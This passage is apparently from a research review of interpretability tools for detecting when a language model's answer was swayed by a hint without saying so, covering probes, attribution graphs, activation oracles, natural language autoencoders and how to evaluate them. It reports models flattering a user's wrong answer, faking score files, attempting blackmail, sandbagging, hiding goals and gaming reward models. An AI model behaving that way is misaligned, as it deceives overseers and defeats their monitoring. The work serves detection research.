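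### Sparse features against ordinary probes

A sparse probe takes the autoencoder's features as input, often only a few of them, instead of the whole activation. This could help when labels are scarce, because the probe has less to learn if a feature already tracks the target concept well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, including with few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Sparse probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The study did not test motivated and aligned cases because it came out a year before Mirtaheri and Belkin's.

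Both kinds of probe in that comparison learned from labels. A feature chosen only by its description uses less information, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Its appeal is that people can read what it is supposed to represent, as long as the description passes tests like those of Ma and colleagues.

### Attribution graphs

Features show what a layer contains but not how the model got from the prompt to the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this for one predicted token, by tracing which features contributed to that token and which earlier features contributed to those.

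Tracing computations through the original model is hard because its feed-forward layers mix many concepts together. Researchers therefore build a replacement model in which a transcoder replaces each feed-forward layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using a few active features. Training it requires no labels for motivated reasoning.

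The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each layer and token, and the candidates for the next token. An edge from source s to target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s → t) is its effective weight, meaning how much each unit of that activity adds to the target. If a feature for "expert" has an activity of 2 and an effective weight of 0.3 on a feature for "answer D", it contributes 0.6. Another feature with an activity of 5 and a weight of −0.1 takes away 0.5.

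To keep these effects linear, the method holds the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. A graph can therefore show what information a head carried from the hint, but not why the head attended to the hint.

### Working backwards from a user's answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025, Anthropic) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its cases is probably the clearest example of motivated reasoning traced inside a model. A user asks for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. The model has no calculator and can't compute this cosine unaided. It writes that the cosine is 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer.

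The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but in the graph, the 0.8 depends on the user's 4 and on the multiplication by 5 that is still to come. The model had apparently divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the user's number. The real cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original one. Lindsey and colleagues test such hypotheses by suppressing groups of features in the original model and measuring what changes. If the model worked backwards from the hint, suppressing the features for the user's 4 should make 0.8 less likely, and suppressing equally active features unrelated to the hint should not. An easier check is to change the hint. If the user claims to have got 3, a model working backwards should report a cosine of 0.6.

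This case was unusually easy to interpret because the model had no other way to get a value for the cosine. On most multiple-choice questions, the model's own knowledge also contributes to the answer. Suppose that, in a graph for the final answer, the hint adds 2 to the logit for B, the model's knowledge adds 3, and the best rival has a logit of 1. Without the hint, B would still win, 3 to 1, so the response is aligned. If knowledge added only 0.5, B would lose without the hint, 0.5 to 1, so the response would be motivated. The edge from the hint has the same weight in both graphs, so to distinguish them we would have to subtract the hint's contribution and check whether B still wins. Even that is approximate, because deleting the hint would also change the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

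Tracing a full chain of thought is also hard, because each graph covers one token. In the cosine problem, a reader could see that 0.8 was the suspicious step. But if a hint works through many small nudges, as Macar and colleagues found, no single token may look suspicious enough to trace.

### CIE-Scorer

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to use traced circuits to score a whole response. Their method, CIE-Scorer, compares the circuits behind each sentence with a representation of the sentence itself. They assume the two will match when the reasoning is faithful.

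Tracing every token would take too much memory, so the method selects a few tokens per sentence to trace. It first discards tokens the model was nearly certain about. For each remaining candidate, it swaps in a different token, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. Tokens that cause larger changes score higher, and the score includes a bonus for uncertainty.

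CIE-Scorer then traces one circuit per sentence, starting from the last selected token and allowing only features at the selected tokens as sources. This saves a lot of memory, but it has a serious drawback for research on hints because the selected tokens all belong to the sentence. Features at the hint's own tokens can't appear in the circuit, so it would lack the link from the user's 4 to the 0.8.

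Next, the method builds two graphs of the whole response, each with one node per sentence. In the internal graph, a neural network compresses each sentence's circuit into a vector. In the external graph, each sentence's vector is the average of the model's layer-15 activations over that sentence, passed through a small adaptor network. The name "external" is slightly misleading, since these vectors also come from inside the model. Both graphs link each sentence to the next and add weighted links to later sentences with similar vectors.

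The unfaithfulness score is the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the graphs:

s = min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i, k) π(j, l)

X₁ and X₂ hold the two graphs' sentence vectors, and A₁ and A₂ hold their link strengths. The matching π assigns the sentences of one graph to those of the other, splitting a sentence among several if necessary, and the method searches for the matching with the smallest total. The first term is large when matched pairs of sentences have different link strengths, and the second is large when matched sentences have different vectors. α sets the balance between the two terms.

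Nothing in this distance uses labels, so CIE-Scorer may look unsupervised. But the network that compresses the circuits and the adaptor both have to learn how to produce comparable vectors, and they learn by minimising

L = (1 − y)s + y max(0, m − s)

averaged over the training responses. The label y is 1 for an unfaithful response and 0 for a faithful one, and m is a target distance. If m is 0.5, a faithful response with a score of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss, which pushes its score down. An unfaithful one with the same score adds 0.3, which pushes its score up until it reaches 0.5. The labels are the specialists' judgments from *FaithCoT-Bench*, and Shen and colleagues also use validation data to set the threshold and other settings. CIE-Scorer is therefore a supervised detector. Only the transcoders and the selection of tokens do without faithfulness labels, and the selection has settings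 tuned on the validation data.

Shen and colleagues tested it on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy and then F1, both in percent, for CIE-Scorer, for a language model that judged the text with a detailed rubric, and for CRV, an earlier method that trains a classifier on statistics of full circuits:

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | Ran out of memory |
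| Common misconceptions | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| Algebra | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 |
| Biology | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | Ran out of memory |

CIE-Scorer did best on every set of questions, but its lead over the judge in F1 is small on the first three, and the judge had no training on these labels. Of the eleven methods that Shen and colleagues compared with theirs, only CRV was trained on the labels, and none was an ordinary supervised probe. CIE-Scorer already averages the layer-15 activations, so it would be easy to train a linear probe on those averages and test how much the circuits contribute. They might add little to the accuracy that the labels and activations provide without them.

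Flagging every wrong answer would be another useful baseline, since that rule did fairly well when Angdembay and colleagues audited detectors on this benchmark. Shen and colleagues report accuracy and F1 instead of AUROC, and they don't score correct and incorrect answers separately, so we can't tell how much of CIE-Scorer's performance comes from recognising mistakes.

The learned vectors transfer unevenly between subjects. A detector trained on the biology questions did slightly better on logic than one trained on logic, but most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the F1 score. Half of the algebra score would be about 36%, roughly what random guessing achieved.

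CIE-Scorer traces 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV and needs about half the peak memory. On the two sets of questions that CRV could finish, it cut the running time by 68% and 47%. It still takes much more computation than a probe, because it has to rewrite part of a sentence for every candidate token and trace a circuit for every sentence. It also works only on models that already have trained transcoders.

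## Translating activations into words

A sparse feature's label is a guess about what the feature represents, and it stays the same whatever text the model is processing. Three newer tools produce words from the activation itself. The Jacobian lens lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, an activation oracle answers questions about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of it. None of these tools needs examples of motivated reasoning. They may help find hints that nobody has thought to test, because a reader may notice an influence without searching for it.

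### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens translates an activation into words as if the remaining layers did nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the usual effect of those layers.

If we change the residual stream slightly at layer l and token t, the final layer's vectors change at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that holds these rates of change. The method averages it over many tokens and texts:

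J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers every token t, every token t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. The lens then multiplies an activation by this matrix before applying the output layer:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J_l h))

W and Norm are the same as in the logit lens, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of words.

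In the earlier model, the final vector holds the logits for B and D in that order, while layer 10 holds them in the opposite order. Suppose that raising the first number at layer 10 by one unit raises the final logit for D by 0.8 in one text and 1.2 in another, and that the second number affects B in the same way. Both effects average to 1, so the averaged matrix swaps the two numbers. It turns a layer-10 vector of (1, 2) into (2, 1), and the lens correctly gives B the higher probability.

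The matrix is measured from the model, so it needs no labels or training. The tuned lens learns its correction by matching the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that when a problem had an unstated intermediate step, it tended to show the final answer instead of that step. Their own lens covers only words that are single tokens. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it shows little besides the next word.

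To test whether the listed words affect the model's replies, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the reply. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part built from the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five replies in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

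In several of Anthropic's safety tests, the lens showed something the model hadn't written. In one, a tool returned a wrong value and Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced it with the right one. The word "secret" appeared in the lens immediately after the wrong value. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared while it wrote the false numbers. Each case is a single transcript, and a lens gives a new list of words at every layer and token, so someone looking for incriminating words has many chances to find one.

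A blackmail test provides stronger evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model. In the test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fakery, the share of responses whose reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The words in the lens therefore reflected something that affected the model's behaviour. But the written reasoning usually mentioned the test as well, so this isn't a good example of an omission.

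A hint word's appearance in the lens is ambiguous. Mentioning a concept in the prompt could bring it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. A concept also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was given no instruction. Finding "expert" in the list for the planet question would therefore show only that the hint was present.

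A word's absence is just as hard to interpret. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense, it chose suitable words, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was instead asked when the events took place. The model had used the tense without being ready to output the word, and an expert's remark might influence its answer in the same way, without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the representations their lens reads.

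### Asking an oracle

A list of words can't answer a specific question, such as whether the user's opinion mattered. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary English. After the copy's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

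h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the method adds (6, 8). The oracle never receives the text that the activations came from.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a system prompt whose instructions the researchers know. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the activations, and any text can supply these examples. Because the labels cover matters such as tone and sentiment, the oracle is unsupervised for motivated reasoning and has to generalise from other questions to detect it.

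Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets, so they could check the oracle's answers. One group of models gave clues to a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% on that task, compared with 52%. For each task, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on validation prompts, which required a small use of labels.

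The oracle names the secret word correctly only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. Someone who doesn't already know the word can't tell whether the oracle's answer is right.

Fine-tuning creates another problem because it changes the model under investigation, while the oracle learned from the original model's activations. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's tastes. On open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The oracle may have missed facts that the activations contained. The activations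 may also have contained few of the facts, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

### An oracle beside a supervised probe

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) directly compare an oracle with a supervised probe in *Telling FIBS*, which concerns lying rather than hints. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about the other models' goals, so that some denials were lies and similar ones were true. They then removed the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the reply "Yes."

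The probe was a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and tokens together. It had learned from about 163,000 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant had knowingly stated a falsehood. The oracle, an unreleased one from the research organisation Transluce, received activations from the same exchange and had to choose whether the assistant had been truthful. Its score was

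P(No) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how strongly the model itself leaned towards admitting the lie when asked the follow-up question. These are the AUROCs for some of the eight models, with the median over all of them:

| Hidden goal | Oracle | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
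| Conceal knowing that the user is female | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Give some users more favourable feedback | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Underperform at maths | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Median of all eight | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The oracle did better than the probe on three models, worse on one and about equally well on the other four. That is a good result for a tool with no training on these lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say the comparison is unequal. The oracle read all 64 layers at every token, while the probe read six layers over the last exchange, and the oracle takes far more compute. Both tools also did only slightly better than the model's own answer to a simple question, shown in the last column.

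The oracle's scores were poorly calibrated, which AUROC does not measure. On five of the eight models, it generally scored lies below 0.5, so anyone who accepted its preferred answer would have concluded that most of the lies were true. The ranking was still good because the oracle scored honest denials even lower. With a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, the oracle caught a median of 43% of lies and the probe 40%. Choosing that threshold requires labelled honest denials.

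Hollinsworth and colleagues used the oracle as a second way to read the activations when their probe failed on the model that underperforms at maths. This model was also the hardest for the oracle, and they suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation brings the goal up. When they put an example of its poor maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That increase supports their explanation better than the oracle's results do. The oracle still reached 0.80 without the example, so the activations contained some information that the probe had missed.

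The oracle was not run on the test with hints because of the cost. In that test, a note told the model which option the answer key favoured, and the probe had to distinguish answers that the note had changed from answers that it merely agreed with. These are close to motivated and aligned cases. They came in pairs from the same questions, so the probe couldn't use question difficulty to tell them apart. The follow-up question was "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" On Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, both the probe and the model's own answer were nearly perfect. But the test included only questions that the model had answered identically ten times out of ten without the note. A model that drops such a firm answer probably has a clear record of having done so, but there may be no such record when a hint gradually sways an uncertain model.

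### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's answer may be a guess prompted by the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking one. Their method trains two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

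L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variance was missing from what the reconstructor could recover.

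This objective requires no labels, but before the main training, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped this initial training in early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The summaries keep the descriptions readable, but they also build Claude's guesses about how models think into the method.

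The main results concern whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

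The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the number of flagged transcripts, and steering it away lowered the number. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the number or left it about the same. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, which is sensible because even if only one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, taking 50 per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss what the model openly writes. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than a text search did, and even descriptions taken right beside a written mention of the test didn't refer to it.

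One of their smaller experiments resembles a case where a model uses a hint without mentioning it. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through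 Anthropic's public service.

In another case, Opus 4.6 received a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions of its activations, it had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the sum. As in a resistant case, the model kept its own answer, but here too its written response omitted how it reached that answer.

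### Invented details and other errors

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text. When the text concerned Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

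All these checks concern claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. They don't establish that claims about the model's thinking are equally accurate. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from the topic and report it even if the activation contained no trace of that motive. For example, from traces of an expert's remark and a changed answer, it could easily infer that "the model defers to the expert."

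The content of the descriptions also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its responses. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint described these flaws as a known phenomenon. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the flaws that explained them. The researchers add that fine-tuning may leave some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, in a form that no verbalizer can put into words.

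They tried turning their verbalizers into oracles by training them to answer questions. Simple wording changes raised or lowered the scores by about ten percentage points. Some oracles confidently invented explanations unrelated to the case. On a test involving hints, some oracles that had first learned to reproduce earlier text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

### Sood's audit of influence

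None of these experiments measured whether a description can separate answers that a hint changed from answers that it didn't. Sood tested this in August 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*. The source is a single blog post without peer review, so its figures need caution despite the careful design.

Sood audited two released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The larger ones, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, didn't fit on the available hardware. Each model answered every question with and without an added influence, always choosing the most probable token. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the answer changed to the option the influence favoured, which matches the definition of a motivated case.

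The questions came from two sets and asked for opinions, so a changed answer couldn't simply be a corrected mistake. In the first set, an invented user stated a view before asking the question, which changed 47% of each model's answers. For 200 survey questions from the second set, Sood used three kinds of influence: a short biography with a stated preference, a claim that most people chose a certain option, and four worked examples that all had the same answer letter. These changed 12–23% of Qwen's answers and 6–9% of Gemma's.

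The verbalizer described the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt, before the model had answered. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in these descriptions and tested it only on questions it hadn't seen. The main AUROCs were 0.814 for the direction of the influence, 0.992 for the answer the model went on to give, and only 0.601 for whether the influence had changed that answer. When there were more than two directions or answers, the classifier only had to distinguish the two most common. Shuffling the outcomes gave an AUROC of about 0.5.

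Sood also trained the classifier on the answer alone and fitted a linear probe to the same activations that the verbalizer had received. These are the AUROCs for whether the answer changed:

| Source of the prediction | Biography | "Most people chose" |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the full activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |
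| Linear probe on one dimension | 0.490 | 0.765 |

The descriptions predicted no better than the answer did. For the claim about most people, a probe restricted to a single dimension of the activation did much better than the whole description, so the verbalizer's input contained useful information that its description left out. The gap was much smaller for the biographies. The post gives the gaps between the full probe and the description as 0.068 and 0.288, which don't quite match its own scores. Sood points out that the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained to answer this one question, while the verbalizer was trained to describe anything.

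The classifier may understate what a careful reader could get from the descriptions. Sood's unswayed trials include resistant cases, which a reader could rule out by comparing the direction of the influence with the answer, if the description gave both. A classifier that only adds up word weights can't make this comparison. If 20 trials in 100 were swayed, 25 aligned and 55 resistant, flagging every match between the influence and the answer would give an AUROC of 0.84, with no information about what the model would have done otherwise. Part of the probe's score may likewise come from detecting resistance. A test on only swayed and aligned trials would be more informative, because the matching rule would score 0.5 on it.

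### The 32 claims, the added sentence and the judge

The descriptions did much better on the first set of questions, with AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.920 for whether the answer had changed. That set has 10,000 rows but only 32 distinct claims, because each claim appears with many different invented users. Sood kept all the trials for a claim together when splitting the data, but trials about different claims still shared a lot of wording, so the classifier could learn phrases that happened to go with swayed answers. The influence also worked far more often on this set. Sood takes the higher scores as a sign that the dataset is easier. The scores are also less certain than the number of trials would suggest, because there are so few distinct claims.

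To find out why the verbalizer leaves this information out, Sood added a sentence to 200 descriptions for each autoencoder, saying either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that the model had reached the answer through its own reasoning. If this information helped to reconstruct the activation, the true sentence should have improved the reconstruction more than the false one. There was no significant difference between them, and both led to worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence of similar length. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this information.

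This explanation is plausible. A fact that occupies one dimension out of thousands may account for very little of the variance, so omitting it would barely increase the reconstruction error. But the test is not decisive, because the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's descriptions. If those never contained such sentences, it could not have learned what they imply about an activation. The test also used the 32-claim set, where the descriptions already predicted swayed answers well, so a true sentence may have added little. Sood's further claim that no prompt or verbalizer could recover the information under this objective goes beyond the evidence.

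Sood had also planned to have a language model judge the descriptions. In a test of 40 pairs, the judge read one description from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial with the same answer, and had to identify the swayed one. It did well when a sentence in the description named the influence, and much worse without one. Sood then added a word to every swayed description that appeared in none of the unswayed ones. The judge picked the right description 43.0% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%.

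Sood interprets this as the judge missing a signal, and dropped the judge from the other experiments. That was reasonable, but the judge may instead have noticed an odd word in one description without knowing that it marked the swayed one, since nothing about the word itself would show this. Sood accepts that the set-up may be to blame. In either case, if a judge finds no sign of influence in a description, that is weak evidence that there is none.

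### Why a description can leave the question open

Even a perfectly accurate description might not establish hint reliance. Suppose the verbalizer outputs "astronomy question, expert favours D, model about to answer D" for the planet question. This would be true whether the response was motivated or aligned. The description covers only the run with the hint, but reliance also depends on what the model would have answered without the hint.

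The activation may still contain clues about that second run, such as how strongly the model's own knowledge supports each option. If the support for D is weak, the expert is probably why the model chose D. To convey this, a description would have to state amounts as well as topics. "Expert favours D" and "uncertain about Saturn" don't show whether B or D would have won without the expert. A probe can use such amounts directly, which may be why Sood's probe found more than the descriptions contained.

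These tools seem more useful for suggesting which influence to test. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated replies. Similarly, if the descriptions kept mentioning an expert, a grader or an applicant's religion, a researcher could delete that detail and run the question again.

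We could also use the reconstructor to test a suggestion without changing the prompt. We would change "expert favours D" to "expert favours B" in the description, rebuild the activation from both versions, and add the difference to the model's activation to see whether the answer changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme that Opus 4.6 was planning, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description. The edit worked only about half the time, even though the model really was planning the rhyme, so an answer that stayed at D would be weak evidence that the model had ignored the expert.

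## How to check a detector against a supervised probe

Hardly any of the detectors described so far have been compared with a supervised probe on motivated and aligned cases. In the closest comparisons, by Hollinsworth and colleagues and by Sood, the methods being compared had different inputs or training. A fair test has to remove such differences and use cases that a detector can't tell apart by some easier cue.

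### Choosing the cases

A single pair of answers can produce the wrong label, so each label should come from many runs. We could run the question 20 times without the hint, and call the response motivated if the model gives the hinted answer at most once and aligned if it gives it at least 19 times. If the model gives the hinted answer in 30% of runs without the hint, this rule labels the response motivated less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run.

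Cleaner labels can raise a probe's score. Angdembay and colleagues labelled 185 of Llama's hinted maths responses as motivated, but only 47 of these came from questions that the model failed on two further attempts. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.818 when only those 47 counted as motivated, compared with 0.752 for all 185, although they split the data differently for the two figures. But dropping unstable questions may also make the test easier, because a hint can change an undecided model's answer without leaving a clear trace. Scoring those questions separately is safer than discarding them.

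A test run after the reasoning should include only motivated and aligned responses, so that comparing the answer with the hint can't distinguish them. Correctness still can, though. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right unaided, and follows every hint when each option is hinted in turn. Of its 100 aligned responses, 80 are correct. Of its 300 motivated responses, only 20 are correct, one for each question the model gets wrong unaided, when the hint gives the right answer. Flagging every wrong answer then gives an AUROC of 0.87. A detector that only picks up whether an answer is true could do almost as well without detecting any reliance on the hint.

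Some researchers hint only at wrong options. Mehta does this because a correct answer after a correct hint could come from either knowledge or the hint. Young picks one wrong option per question at random and uses it for every type of hint. In a test of motivated against aligned cases, this design makes every answer wrong, so a detector can't separate the cases by correctness. It could still separate them by difficulty, because the aligned responses come only from questions the model gets wrong without a hint, while many of the motivated ones come from questions it gets right.

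We can control for both by keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong without a hint and comparing responses to the same question. If A is correct and the model answers B without a hint, a hint for B can produce an aligned response, and hints for C and D can produce motivated ones, all of them wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, only a fifth of the questions remain for this test, and the result may not hold for easier questions. The test would still be a useful check on the main result.

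### Putting both detectors on equal terms

The detector and the probe should read the same model's activations at the same layer and token, and we should score them on the same held-out questions. We should split the data by question rather than by response, because each question produces four or five responses that share much of their text. Mirtaheri and Belkin do this by keeping every hinted version of a question together in either the training set or the test set. If a detector needs more input than the probe, as an oracle that reads every layer does, we can train another probe on that larger input.

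Researchers must fix each detector's settings before anyone looks at the test labels. For a probe, these include the layer and regularisation strength, which they can choose using validation questions. A detector described as needing no labels should get its layer and sign from a rule, such as always using the last layer. If it uses some validation labels, a fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same number. We could also train probes on 20, 100 and 1,000 labels to find how many they need to outperform the detector, which would show developers how much labelling the detector saves.

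To compare the two AUROCs, we can draw a new sample of the test questions with replacement, recompute both AUROCs, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the differences between them shows how confident we can be that one detector is better. All responses to a question should stay together in the sampling, because they aren't independent.

The comparison also needs baselines that use less information than activations taken after the reasoning, such as the final answer, its correctness and the length of the text. Length can matter a lot. On the correct answers in *FaithCoT-Bench*, Angdembay and colleagues found that the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.620. A score that counted unsupported steps also beat chance, but it fell to chance when they divided it by the total number of steps.

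They tried several such baselines on their hinted maths responses too:

| What the classifier reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| The text, through a language encoder | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Activations from the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |

The probe in the last row beats the best baseline by about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. These margins are much smaller than its lead over guessing, partly because the unmotivated responses came from questions the model had solved unaided.

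### Correcting for the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which inflates the score because some layer will do well by luck. Angdembay and colleagues correct for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels among the responses, run the probe at every layer with the shuffled labels, and record the best AUROC. After B shuffles, they calculate

T = max over layers ℓ of AUROC(ℓ)

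p = (1 + number of shuffles in which T is at least as high as with the real labels) / (B + 1)

Each shuffle applies the same new order of labels to all layers, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers.

Suppose the best of 32 layers scores 0.66. In 200 shuffles, that layer scores at least 0.66 three times, but the best layer in each shuffle does so 25 times. Testing the original layer alone gives p = 4/201, or 0.02, which looks significant. Correcting for having picked the best of 32 layers gives p = 26/201, or 0.13.

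The same test works for detectors built without labels if T is the maximum over every layer, component and sign the researcher tried. It takes very little compute, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the detector's scores. But it guards only against chance results. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and question difficulty, so a probe that measures only difficulty would pass.

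Angdembay and colleagues used this test on the specialists' labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. They ran each stored response through the model that had written it, took the activations at the last token, and trained separate linear probes for correct and incorrect answers:

| Answers | Model | Responses | Best layer's AUROC | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Llama-3.1-8B | 144 | 0.709 | 0.01–0.03 |
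| Incorrect | Qwen-2.5-7B | 126 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Correct | Llama-3.1-8B | 163 | 0.759 | 0.19 |
| Correct | Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The highest score in the table isn't significant. Only 26 of Llama's correct answers had unfaithful reasoning, so chance could easily produce a high score, and the version of the probe used in the permutation test scored only 0.679. For Llama's incorrect answers, the probe scored 0.67 when the layer was chosen within the training data. That is modest, but the scores based on text and answer probabilities had shown no detectable signal in this group.

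Probes trained on incorrect answers did little better than chance on correct ones, and vice versa, with average AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that unfaithful mistakes and after-the-fact justifications of correct answers may be different phenomena, which the models encode along different directions. With so few responses, noisy labels could also explain the failure.

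### What a probe's success certifies

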